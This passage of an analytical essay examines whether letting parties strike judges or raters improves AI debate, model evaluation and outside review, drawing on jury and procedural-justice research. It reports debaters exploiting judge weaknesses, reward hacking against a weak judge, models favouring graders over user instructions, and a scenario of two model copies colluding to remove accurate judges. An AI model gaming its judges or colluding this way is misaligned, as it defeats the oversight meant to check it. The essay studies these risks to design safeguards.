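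There is still little evidence for this remedy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion helped mixed panels of AI judges, but the researchers did not test voting on such panels. Their debaters also argued for assigned answers, so they could not search for the claims on which judges were weakest. That kind of search is the danger that most concerns Voudouris, Witte and Akata.

Strikes could undo much of the benefit of a diverse pool. Suppose five of nine candidates fall for moving stories and four don't. A random panel of three has a majority of resistant judges 40% of the time. If each side can strike three candidates, the dishonest debater removes three resistant judges and the honest one removes three gullible judges. That leaves two gullible judges and one resistant judge, so the dishonest debater always wins with a moving story.

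If the numbers were reversed, with five resistant candidates and four gullible ones, strikes would raise the chance of a resistant majority from 60% to 100%. Mutual strikes protect the panel against any trick that works on fewer than half of the pool, but give it no protection against one that works on slightly more than half, so a debater trained to win would have a strong reason to look for a trick that fools a slight majority.

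Strikes can also shut out the resistant judges if they are a small minority, as Takatsuji warns. If only three of the nine judges resist moving stories, the dishonest debater strikes all three. The Quantile mechanism would keep one of them, but that judge would lose a simple vote two to one. A lone dissenter could matter if the judges discussed the case before voting, since outnumbered judges who were right held out more often in Carro and colleagues' mixed panels.

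Some diversity would survive, because debaters can strike judges only for differences they know about. This protects human panels more than AI ones. A debater may meet a human judge only once, but it could face the same few AI judges thousands of times in training and learn exactly which of them its tricks fail on.

### Vetoing questions instead of judges

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a paper from UK AISI, proposes another remedy, which keeps the judges but lets a debater veto some of their answers. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. The debate depends on people's answers to many smaller questions. Bob may overrule their answers on only a small fraction of the questions, such as 1%.

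If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if people answered any 1% of the questions wrongly. This protects the result without anyone having to know which answers are wrong. It also wastes less than a strike, which throws out all of a judge's answers to get rid of a few bad ones.

Strikes make true statements harder to defend when only a narrow set of facts supports them. One commenter on the post considers a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. Questions about that program are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule every answer that helps Alice.

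The right limit is also hard to set. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards unusual questions where people err far more often. Nobody can measure the error rate on questions whose true answers are unknown. One suggestion in the discussion is to raise the limit until the debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly, but this would base the limit on what the developer can tolerate rather than on what is safe.

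Unlike mutual strikes, the veto belongs only to Bob. It helps the side with the true answer if Alice's statement is false, but it may block her statement if it is true. The veto would therefore be sensible where accepting a false claim, such as a claim that a model is safe, does more damage than rejecting a true one.

### Tailoring arguments to known judges

A debater that knows enough about the judges to strike some of them can also tailor its arguments to those who remain. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied something close to this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using 145 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas.

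The researchers first asked four AI models for their own views, repeating and rewording each question to check that the answers were stable. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model, and let the model choose which side to defend. In one case the model put duty above retribution, so they described a vindictive judge drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely abandoned their own view when they were given no description of the judge.

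This shows that models try to please a judge they know about, but not that it works. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, an AI model told to be objective, and it never played the part described to the debaters. With this neutral judge, the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had originally said they believed. Switching sides may therefore make a debater less persuasive, and the judge's sympathy would have to make up for that.

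In most AI debates, the debaters cannot choose a side and can only adjust what they say. Knowing the judge's profile did not help Rahman and colleagues' debaters mislead AI judges, but neither study trained its debaters to win. The critic trained by Wells and colleagues found its judge's weakness without a description of the judge, by seeing which arguments earned a reward. Keeping the judges' profiles secret would do little to stop a debater that can practise on the same judges.

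The 2025 study also suggests that choosing the judge may matter more than tailoring the arguments. When the researchers repeated a question with different debaters, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time, however well each side had argued. Carro and colleagues attribute much of this to the judge's prior views, though on some questions one side may have been easier to defend. A debater would gain more from striking a judge who already favors the other side than from arguing better.

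An organiser could allow strikes but discourage debaters from tailoring their arguments to the judges by using two copies of each debater. One copy would see the judges' profiles and make the strikes, and the other would argue without seeing the profiles. The arguing copy could still guess a little about the judges because its own side had accepted them.

### What the honest side can do with the same information

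One reply is that the side with the true answer gets the same information. It can strike the judges who are easiest to mislead and explain to the rest why a tempting argument is wrong.

When the two sides strike candidates, giving them equal information about the candidates does more to prevent a loss in accuracy than to produce a gain. If both sides can tell the candidates in the first pool apart, the panel is right 78.5% of the time, about the same as for a random draw. If only the dishonest side could, and its opponent struck at random, the figure would be 68.5%. If only the honest side could, it would be 87.3%. Brokerage firms had this kind of information advantage over their customers in choosing arbitrators.

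The honest side can expect to gain more from rebutting its opponent than from striking judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared two ways of training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the model submitted solutions with no opponent, it learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

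This success depended on the rules. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. The researchers think debate training probably teaches models to exploit the judge's weaknesses by default.

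Speaking last can also help a debater win. Wells and colleagues attribute their critic's success partly to its having the final word. When debaters took turns in the 2025 study, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. Even an honest debater that knew the judge perfectly could lose if it couldn't answer the last attack.

The Google DeepMind researchers found that hacking began sooner with an even weaker judge, but an extra round in which the solver could reply to its critic made up for this. A panel that has lost its ablest members to strikes is also a weaker judge, so its debates may need to run longer.

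## Do people accept a verdict more when they helped choose the judge?

They probably do, but the evidence is indirect. People think a procedure is fairer when they can present their own case, even if they lose. In one experiment, defendants were also more satisfied with a trial when they had chosen their own lawyer. But no published experiment appears to have compared how readily people accept a verdict when they could choose their judge and when they could not. Greater acceptance would not prove greater legitimacy, because people can feel fairly treated by a panel they have good reason to reject.

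### Feeling fairly treated

The psychologist Tom Tyler defines legitimacy as a "psychological property" that leads people to believe an authority is proper and just. *What Makes an Impartial Jury?*, an undergraduate thesis (Freitag 2023), adopts this definition. A survey can measure legitimacy in this sense, but it cannot show whether people have good reason for what they believe. Suppose a developer picks fifteen raters who all favour it, then invites a patients' group to strike six. The group might feel well treated, but it would have no good reason to accept the verdict.

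*Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution* reports an experiment in which researchers led 111 male students to believe that they faced a charge of wrongdoing, though the students knew they were innocent. Some had an adversary trial, with a lawyer for each side, and the others did not. The researchers assigned each student a verdict of guilty or innocent, so the type of trial could not have made the verdicts more accurate. Students who had an adversary trial still thought the verdict fairer, more accurate and less biased than the other students did.

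An adversary hearing may deserve some of the trust people place in it. *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, describes an experiment on bias. Half of the people who were to decide a case were first given a series of earlier cases, in most of which the same kind of action was unlawful. Everyone then heard 50 statements about the new case, 25 for each side. The earlier cases influenced verdicts less when two opposing presenters gave the statements than when one person gave them all.

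### Being heard

Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of control over a dispute. *What Is Procedural Justice?* defines process control as control over the opportunity to present evidence, and decision control as control over the final decision. Vetoing a judge gives a party neither kind of control, only some influence over who makes the decision.

In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, students went on trial in an imaginary business espionage case. Some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent, and some had no information. Each had either an adversary trial or an "inquisitorial" one, in which a single lawyer working for the judge presented the evidence. Some were found guilty and others not guilty. Both the defendants and the people watching preferred the adversary trial.

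In another experiment, students in the United States, England, France and Germany made the same choice. Students who did not yet know which side of a case they would be on also made it, which suggests that they were not just picking whatever would help them win.

The students preferred to give a third party more control over the decision when their interests conflicted, when time was short or when there was a clear standard to apply. Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel, who ran the shadow jury experiment in Illinois, pointed out in a 1977 review of the book that the rules did not let the students compromise, which is how most real disputes end. They also objected that students might not represent other adults, and that the inquisitorial trials were sometimes a parody of European ones, where opposing lawyers also take part.

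The central finding has held up better than the comparison between legal systems. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) summarise it as showing that people see a procedure as fairer if they can express their views and argue their case, even when the result is bad for them.

The chance to change the result cannot be the only reason people value speaking. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave students a task with a production goal. Some could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke.

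In two experiments in *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?*, people who spoke after a decision reacted more negatively than those who spoke before it, but only when the leader seemed confident. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 students, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair students thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not.

If strikes work in the same way, a party might value having them even if it never uses them all. It would also use them before the verdict, when they can still affect it. But striking a judge differs from being heard, because a party can strike six judges without telling anyone its side of the case.

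### Choosing a lawyer

The closest experiment varied who chose the defendant's lawyer. Latour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, put 99 male students on trial, all of whom thought they were innocent, while another 124 people watched. There were four kinds of trial, each of which added one feature to the one before:

| Trial | Lawyers | On the defendant's side? | Who chose the defendant's lawyer? |
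|---|---|---|---|
| Single investigator | One | No | – |
| Double investigator | Two | No | – |
| Assigned adversary | Two | One of them | The experimenter |
| Choice adversary | Two | One of them | The defendant |

Only the last kind of trial satisfied defendants significantly more than the first. It was also the only one that made them significantly more satisfied with a guilty verdict. The people watching were more satisfied with the procedure when there was a second lawyer, but whose side the lawyer was on and who had chosen him made no significant difference.

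In their review of Thibaut and Walker's book, Diamond and Zeisel describe the defendants' result a little differently. They write that each of the three features added about the same amount of satisfaction. Both descriptions could be right, because with only about 25 defendants in each group, the increase from each feature may have been too small to detect by itself.

This suggests that defendants value choice, but it is weak evidence about choosing judges. The defendants who chose a lawyer already had one on their side, so the experiment does not show what choice would have done without an ally, and striking a judge never provides one. Latour also thought that the opportunity to present evidence probably explained the effects, and striking a judge does not give a party more opportunity to do that. Another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments is consistent with this, since making the judge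 more active or more passive had no effect on how just people thought the procedure was.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable to strikes but harder to interpret. The Arizona trial lawyers surveyed by Fradella and colleagues missed their strikes, but a lawyer's regret at losing control doesn't show that a client would refuse to accept a verdict. Diamond and colleagues argue that strikes help litigants feel fairly treated even when the strikes fail to remove jurors who cannot judge the evidence fairly. This is plausible, but their court records don't measure how the litigants felt.

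### What onlookers see

Most people affected by a verdict did not take part in the case, and they seem to care more about who is on the panel than about who chose it. Moro and Van der Linden cite an experiment by Diamond and colleagues (2009) in which people eligible for jury service rated trial outcomes as significantly fairer when the jury was racially mixed. Ellis and Diamond's earlier paper, *Race, Diversity, and Jury Composition* (2003), also presented evidence that it is harmful for a jury to appear partial, and recommended making juries more mixed.

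Freitag examined the same question in two preregistered survey experiments with equal numbers of Black and white respondents. In the first, respondents picked the jury they thought would be most impartial, and they chose more Black jurors if they knew the defendant was Black. This is one of the few experiments in which people chose the jurors, but they were not parties to a case and had no verdict to accept.

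In the second experiment, people read descriptions of trials that varied the race of the defendant and the jury. They thought a jury mostly of one race was less fair, whatever the defendant's race, so they did not simply want the jury to match the defendant. The drop in perceived fairness was larger for mostly white juries. People rated mixed juries as fairer than juries whose race the description did not mention.

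This preference has a practical basis. *Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023) describes an experiment by Samuel Sommers in which mock juries decided a racially charged case. Half of the juries were all white, and half had four white and two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated longer and more accurately. White jurors themselves made fewer factual mistakes and raised more of the evidence when they sat on a mixed jury. These benefits came from discussion, so they may not carry over to raters who work alone.

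Strikes could therefore make the parties more willing to accept a verdict but make onlookers less willing. The parties can remove the judges they fear most. Onlookers have no say, and may see a panel whose minority members were struck because their views differed from the majority's. If Latour's observers are typical, knowing that the parties chose the panel would not make up for this.

A larger panel could avoid that drawback and reassure onlookers without taking strikes away from the parties. In the civil trials Diamond and colleagues studied, where the opposing sides' strikes offset each other, 28.1% of six-person juries had no Black member, compared with 2.1% of twelve-person juries.

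The people who rate AI systems are usually anonymous. Freitag's results suggest that a developer that says nothing about its raters would earn less trust from onlookers than one whose panel is visibly mixed. The effect may not go far beyond a single verdict, though, because in Freitag's experiment a mixed jury made the trial seem fairer but generally did not make people see the courts as more legitimate.

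### What gives raters their standing

Whether anyone has good reason to accept a panel's ratings depends on what the raters are for. Coyne argues that developers should decide this separately for each kind of question and choose raters to match:

| Question | Role of the raters | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Should a model sound excited or neutral? | To extend the developer's judgment | People likely to answer as the developer would |
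| Did the model give the right dose of a medicine? | To supply evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | To supply evidence about the community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well |
| Should a model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | To exercise authority | A random or representative group |

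If the raters' job is to apply the developer's judgment, a critic who dislikes that judgment should argue with the developer instead of vetoing its raters. Coyne allows one exception, when the developer wants the model to follow the community's standards. The raters should then be people who know those standards, and a critic might be better than the developer at spotting raters who don't.

For questions of fact, the value of a veto is its effect on accuracy, which depends on the pool of judges. Coyne adds that people sometimes recognise a harm only because they are exposed to it. If a developer vetoes the one rater who has lived with a disease, the panel may lose evidence that nobody else can supply, even if that rater's views are far from typical.

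When raters are meant to represent a community's views, strikes can make the panel badly misrepresent them. Suppose six of fifteen raters, or 40%, find a joke about religion offensive. The developer, which wants its model to tell the joke, strikes those six. A religious group strikes the six people who mind it least. None of the three remaining raters finds the joke offensive, so the panel's offense rate is 0%. The Quantile mechanism would seat one offended rater and two others, giving 33%, the closest a panel of three can get to 40%.

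The damage is more serious if raters have authority of their own, because strikes also weaken the random or representative selection that gives them that authority. In a random draw, each of the fifteen raters has a one in five chance of a seat. After the strikes, the three in the middle are certain of a seat and the other twelve have no chance. The panel can then no longer claim to represent the population on the grounds that anyone could have been chosen.

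A developer's strikes are especially hard to reconcile with this kind of authority. According to Coyne, raters need to be independent of the developer, and they lose that independence when they are chosen for agreeing with it. Giving a critic the same number of strikes does not restore it, because the raters would then owe their places to two interested parties instead of one.

Juries are a partial answer, because they keep much of their authority even though lawyers strike some candidates. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Coyne cites, traces that authority both to random selection and to juries' ability to find the truth. The number of strikes matters a great deal. If the developer and the religious group had one strike each and an official drew three raters from the remaining thirteen, five of the six offended raters would still be in the draw. The expected share of offended people on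 the panel would be 38%, almost the same as in the pool.

### The argument from consent

Strikes might give a panel legitimacy even if they make it less representative. The argument is that people who agree to a procedure have reason to accept its result, that parties who use their strikes have agreed to the panel, and that the parties are the people the verdict binds.

Agreeing on the judges gives the parties a reason to comply with the verdict, but not a reason to believe it. Rootclaim's founder paid his lost bet and still thought the judges were wrong. Compliance is enough to settle a bet, but when a panel decides whether a medical model is safe, people also need a reason to believe the verdict, which the parties' consent cannot provide.

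Using a strike also probably doesn't mean agreeing to whoever is left. Suppose the patients' group distrusts raters 1 to 10 of the fifteen but has only six strikes. It strikes 1 to 6 and the developer strikes 10 to 15, which leaves a panel of raters 7, 8 and 9, all of whom the group distrusts. The group may still have agreed to the procedure, but only if it knew enough about the raters to use its strikes and could have refused the procedure without losing all say.

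Leshem, in *Jury Selection as Election* (2019), defends strikes without relying on consent. A court forces people to stand trial, and strikes give them a say in who will have power over them, much as elections give citizens a say in who governs. Jurors are then like trustees, who owe the parties a just decision but do not have to do what the parties want. On this view, it makes sense that parties need not explain their strikes, just as voters need not explain their votes, and that defendants who face heavier punishments get more strikes.

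Leshem accepts that letting parties strike jurors makes juries less representative and gives some citizens less chance to serve. Leshem sees the present system as a compromise, in which courts respect the public's claim by drawing the pool at random and the parties' claim by then letting them strike jurors from it.

The argument from consent assumes that the parties are the people bound by the verdict. This is its weakest premise, because most of a model's users are not parties. Coyne notes that only the designers have consented to the raters' authority. Leshem's argument has the same gap when the parties don't have to live with the decision.

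In AI debate, even the parties' consent is doubtful. An AI debater may strike judges because its training rewards winning, and the developer could presumably train it to accept any panel. It does not risk losing liberty or property, as a defendant in court might. If an AI system had interests, its agreement might carry some moral weight, but one would still have to show that it could have refused. Letting debaters strike judges might make the remaining judges less biased, but it does not currently give users a reason to accept their verdicts.

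### Giving the strikes to the public

The best reply is to let people who can speak for those affected strike judges. In a dispute over medical advice, a patients' group could strike raters on behalf of users. In a debate between two AI systems, outside critics or public representatives, rather than the debaters, could strike judges.

Leshem's argument supports this and goes further. It would take strikes away from the state, because the state imposes the court's power and is not subject to it. A developer that sets up a panel to judge its own model is in a similar position to the state. But if a regulator ran the panel and could take the model off the market, the developer would be subject to the regulator's power, and the same argument would give it strikes.

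Letting only one side strike raters would tilt the panel. If the patients' group strikes the six raters who lean furthest towards the developer and an official draws three of the other nine at random, the panel's expected average rank rises from 8 to 11. Leshem would not consider this a loss of impartiality as long as nobody on the panel should have been removed for cause. But the developer could fairly complain that only the patients' group had shaped the panel. A neutral official could meet part of that complaint by first removing careless or clearly biased raters, which would leave the group less room to tilt the panel.

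It also matters who chose the representatives. A patients' group may speak mainly for its members, or for people with one disease. Its claim to represent other users needs some basis, such as an election or the random selection that, in Coyne's account, gives raters authority. Randomly chosen citizens would have a better claim, but perhaps they should then rate the model themselves.

Sometimes members of the public should judge a model's answers themselves, as with the question about the 2020 election. But few of them can tell whether a model has recommended the right dose of a medicine. In such cases, citizens could question a pool of qualified doctors, strike those whose ties or attitudes worried them, and rely on the rest for evidence. Coyne describes a similar division of labour in Collective Constitutional AI, where a body chosen to represent the public writes the principles and an AI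 system applies them.

This arrangement could still make verdicts somewhat less accurate, because citizens might mistake a blunt manner for bias and strike the best doctors. It could also mislead people about who was in charge. Coyne warns that a developer may appear to hand responsibility to its raters when it has kept most of the control. A developer could advertise the public's veto while still writing the instructions, choosing the pool and deciding how to combine the ratings. The veto might then make people more willing to accept the result, even though it had given them little control over it.

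## What would a strike procedure for AI raters have to settle?

Before a developer and its critics could share control over a panel of raters, they would have to agree on who gets strikes, how many they get, and what happens if they never finish choosing the panel. Juries, arbitration and debate tournaments offer some guidance, but they differ from AI rating, so the answers are proposals rather than findings.

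### Who counts as a party

Strikes balance out only if the two parties want opposite results, so the developer must not be able to pick a friendly critic. Suppose the same fifteen raters are ranked from most to least favourable to the developer, with three seats to fill and six strikes a side. Real opponents would leave raters 7, 8 and 9. A developer and an ally posing as its critic could strike raters 4 to 15 and leave 1, 2 and 3, even though each side used only its own six strikes.

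Someone else should therefore choose the critic. A neutral official could invite applications and prefer groups that had disputed the developer's claim before anyone proposed a panel. The official could also ask each party to rank the raters privately. If the parties are real opponents, their rankings should be roughly opposite once the official has removed the careless raters, whom neither side wants.

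An ally could submit a false ranking to look like an opponent. But in one version of Takatsuji's procedure, the official makes the strikes from the rankings, so the false ranking would also commit the ally to the strikes an opponent would make. A party can also rank some raters as equal, and the official follows the other party's preference among them.

### Three parties or more

Adding a third party can make it impossible to satisfy everyone. Suppose the developer, a patients' group and a doctors' association must choose one rater from five. The developer approves of A, B and C, the patients' group of C, D and E, and the doctors of A, B and D. Each party approves of a majority of the five, so under Takatsuji's stricter standard each should be able to insist on someone it approves of. But no candidate has the approval of all three, because the patients' group rejects A and B, the doctors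 reject C, the developer rejects D, and both the developer and the doctors reject E.

Adding seats doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are six raters and three seats, and each party fills one seat. If a party dislikes two of the six, at most one of those two should end up on the panel. The other two parties could seat both, so the party needs to strike one of them before the other parties have both chosen. The first two parties to choose must therefore each have a strike before the third chooses. Those two strikes could remove the only two raters the third party likes, leaving it with none on the panel, although it deserves one seat. Takatsuji shows that every other way of dividing the choices in this example fails too.

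The simplest approach is to give each side one set of strikes, however many parties are on it. Two patients' groups that both think the model is dangerous would share a set, much as FINRA would require separate claimants to agree on a joint ranking. This stops the developer from gaining strikes by bringing in allies, but it doesn't help a group that agrees with neither side.

Such a group might do better with reserved seats. Cohen and colleagues describe the citizen commissions that draw electoral districts in states such as Colorado, Michigan and California. Nonpartisan bodies vet the applicants, part of the selection is random, and the rules typically require equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans plus a group of unaffiliated members. But raters don't register with a party, so an official would have to sort them by their answers to test questions, and the parties would argue about the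 sorting.

Chance may be hard to avoid with many parties. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin on how groups of any size can choose one option. In that paper, the methods that guarantee each member as good a result as possible either combine vetoes with a form of random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen member decides, or rely entirely on chance.

### One question or the whole pool

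Striking raters separately for each question would be impractical for training data. At six strikes a side for each comparison, NVIDIA's dataset would have needed almost 486,000 strikes. Striking raters once for the whole project would have little effect, because twelve strikes would remove less than 0.2% of NVIDIA's raters.

Parties could have thousands of strikes instead, but nobody would read thousands of profiles. The parties would probably fall back on rules such as removing everyone from a certain country, the kind of strike an organiser should most want to prevent. Courts seem to have met a similar difficulty in mass litigation, where judges pick a few cases for early trials. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison of two such proceedings, which found that judges relied more on random selection and less on the parties as the number of cases grew.

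Strikes are better suited to small panels that evaluate a finished model or judge a debate. Even there, it makes sense to hold a separate round of strikes for each topic, because a rater who is inconsistent about privacy may be good at judging medical questions.

### How many strikes

Giving each side more strikes removes more partisans, but it also lets a party eliminate a larger group. Suppose five of the fifteen raters are nurses. After each side makes its strikes, an official draws three people at random from those left. In the middle column of the table, the developer strikes only nurses and the patients' group strikes only the other raters. In the last column, both sides strike the people who lean furthest against them.

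| Strikes per side | Chance that a nurse gets a seat | Chance that one of the four most partisan raters gets a seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 64% |
| 1 | 71% | 42% |
| 2 | 66% | 0% |
| 3 | 58% | 0% |
| 4 | 43% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

Two strikes a side are enough for this pool. A pool with more partisans would need more, but neither side should have as many as five. Under Takatsuji's basic test, five people in a pool of fifteen deserve one of three seats, and a side with five strikes could remove all of them.

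The final random draw matters as much as the limit on strikes. Without the draw, the parties would have to strike raters until only three remained, which takes six strikes each. If the dispute is about values and both parties know the raters equally well, the Quantile mechanism would give a wider spread of views than either strikes alone or limited strikes followed by a draw.

### What ends a deadlock

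If a random draw settles deadlocks, a party that prefers the draw may cause a deadlock to get it. Cohen and colleagues consider a rule under which both parties report how they rank the raters. If the reports match, the official seats the most representative panel, and if they differ, the official draws a panel at random. Unless both parties are indifferent between the most representative panel and a random one, one of them prefers the draw and can get it by lying.

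The default should therefore take effect without rewarding either party for holding out. Each side could have a week to strike, after which any unused strikes lapse and the official draws the panel from everyone left. Limiting the number of strikes keeps the list from running out, so the parties can't get stuck as Wilf and Kirsch did.

A party could still cause delay earlier by disputing the question or the rules. The agreement should specify what happens to the model in the meantime. For example, it could allow the developer to keep selling the model for no more than a month without a verdict.

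### What the parties may learn about raters

Parties need information about raters to strike sensibly, but crowd workers usually take these jobs anonymously. Removing their names gives them little protection. NVIDIA's dataset had an average of about 83 raters from each country or region. Dividing them by sex and five age bands would leave about eight per group, and someone who knew a rater's degree subject could then identify them.

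A profile could instead carry a code number that changes with every panel, and show:

- how often the rater agreed with known answers on test questions
- how consistently the rater scored repeated items
- any tie to either party
- the rater's answers to two or three questions about the subject in dispute

The last item is the most useful to the parties and also the most sensitive. An organiser should tell raters beforehand who will see their answers, and pay them for the screening even if a party strikes them.

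Profiles should leave out how often a rater has favoured developers, because raters who want more work might deliberately balance their judgments, like the arbitrators in Klement and Neeman's model. A developer that has used the same contractor may already have these records. An official would then have to share them with the critic or, better, exclude any rater who had recently worked for the developer.

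### Checking strikes for discrimination

The official can collect raters' race, sex and age and withhold them from the parties. This makes direct discrimination harder, though a party may guess these traits from the raters' answers. The official can also use the data to check the strikes for discrimination afterwards.

A single panel is weak evidence of whether a party strikes raters because of their group. If three of fifteen raters belong to a minority and a party has two strikes, both will fall on the minority by chance once in 35 panels. Over ten such panels, a party striking without regard to group would remove four minority raters on average. It would remove ten or more with its twenty strikes in only about one in 600 such series, so chance would be a poor explanation for that result. Courts applying *Batson* usually have to judge a lawyer's motives from one trial, but a developer that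 evaluates models every few months would soon have enough strikes on record to check for a pattern.

That pattern would show that the party's strikes fell unequally, but not why. As with the debate judges, an auditor could compare minority raters with others who gave similar answers. The parties should also agree in advance what happens after a bad result. For example, an official could penalize a party by halving its strikes on the next panel, without having to prove a motive.

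### When the parties are AI systems

Two copies of one model can argue opposite sides without having opposite interests. If training rewards only winning, one copy's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to cooperate. But developers can't be sure that a trained model cares only about its reward in the debate. Suppose both copies would rather face careless judges. They could use their six strikes to remove the six most accurate judges from the pool of nine whose chances of being right run from 50% to 90%. The remaining three would reach the right verdict 57.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% when the copies strike as opponents.

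There is some reason to worry about how models would use strikes. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as training continues. A model with strikes could also influence who graded it, which those models could not.

Organisers could check for cooperation by having both copies choose their strikes secretly and at the same time. Two random sets of three names from nine share one name on average, but true opponents should rarely strike the same judge. If the copies often did, organisers could check how those judges performed on questions with known answers. The overlap would be harmless if the judges had done poorly, but a serious warning of cooperation if they had done well.

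AI strikers are easier to audit for discrimination than people are, because an official can change one detail of a judge's profile, such as sex, and rerun the same choice a thousand times.

A strike procedure doesn't help if the developer controls both sides. The developer trains both debaters, writes their instructions and usually supplies the judges, so giving each debater three strikes amounts to giving the developer six. Using a rival company's model for one side would help a little, but giving that side's strikes to an outside critic would help more, because the critic can want the developer to lose.

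### Who chooses the outside evaluators

Developers also choose most of the outside organisations that inspect their models. In autumn 2026, two leading companies began bringing such evaluators into their offices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

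OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI picked them. Critics do not appear to have had a say at either company.

OpenAI also controls which individuals take part. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible and make the power resemble a challenge for cause, except that OpenAI decides whether its own challenge succeeds.

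AI Safety Verified's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewer. This gives a second body a veto over the reviewer, but that body is part of the company's own governance.

Critics of AI raters would use a veto if they had one. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says that an accountant with comparable ties could not audit a client. METR relies on donations and has promised to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. A neutral official could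 reasonably uphold or reject a challenge to METR on these grounds.

Money raises similar objections. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz counts this in Goodfire's favour, though he thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like contracting.

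An evaluator chosen by a company can still disagree with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers often can't check outside evaluators' judgments about AI, because the AI company can withhold the evidence. Anthropic can require redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed evidence.

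OpenAI's terms are tighter in some respects. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Critics told NPR that the evaluators' access was far too narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

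Secrecy makes the choice of evaluator more important, because outsiders can't see the evidence and have to trust the evaluator. But ordinary strikes would work badly, because the two companies named only six organisations between them, each with its own specialism. If a critic or a company struck the only biosecurity group, there might be nobody left able to do the job.

Shortlisting would suit this small field better. If five organisations were qualified, critics could name three and the company could choose one of them. Critics could also have the right to challenge individual staff on the same grounds as OpenAI can, and someone independent would decide. At present, Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of management, but a critic would probably want someone outside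 the organisation to make the final decision.

### A full procedure

Suppose the patients' group disputes the developer's claim that fewer than 2% of its model's answers about drug doses could seriously harm someone. The two sides agree to let a panel of nine doctors decide, with a university acting as the official.

1. The parties agree on the question in writing. A narrow question is easier to answer, but it may leave out worse dangers, such as the model failing to recognise an emergency.

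2. The university draws 60 doctors at random from a list of volunteers. The list may already lack some kinds of doctor, and strikes can't put them back. Cohen and colleagues cite research on juries in which geographic gaps among the people seated closely followed gaps in the pool.

3. The doctors rate test answers, some of them twice. The university removes those who are careless or have ties to either party, then draws 30 of the rest. Someone has to decide the right answers to the test, and, as the PluriHarms data suggest, even a fair test can change the panel's leanings.

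4. Both parties receive the same 30 coded profiles for a week. The developer can afford analysts to study them, and the patients' group may have only volunteers, so equal information doesn't guarantee equal skill.

5. Each party secretly submits up to four strikes. Whichever party is wrong about the claim will want to strike the most capable doctors.

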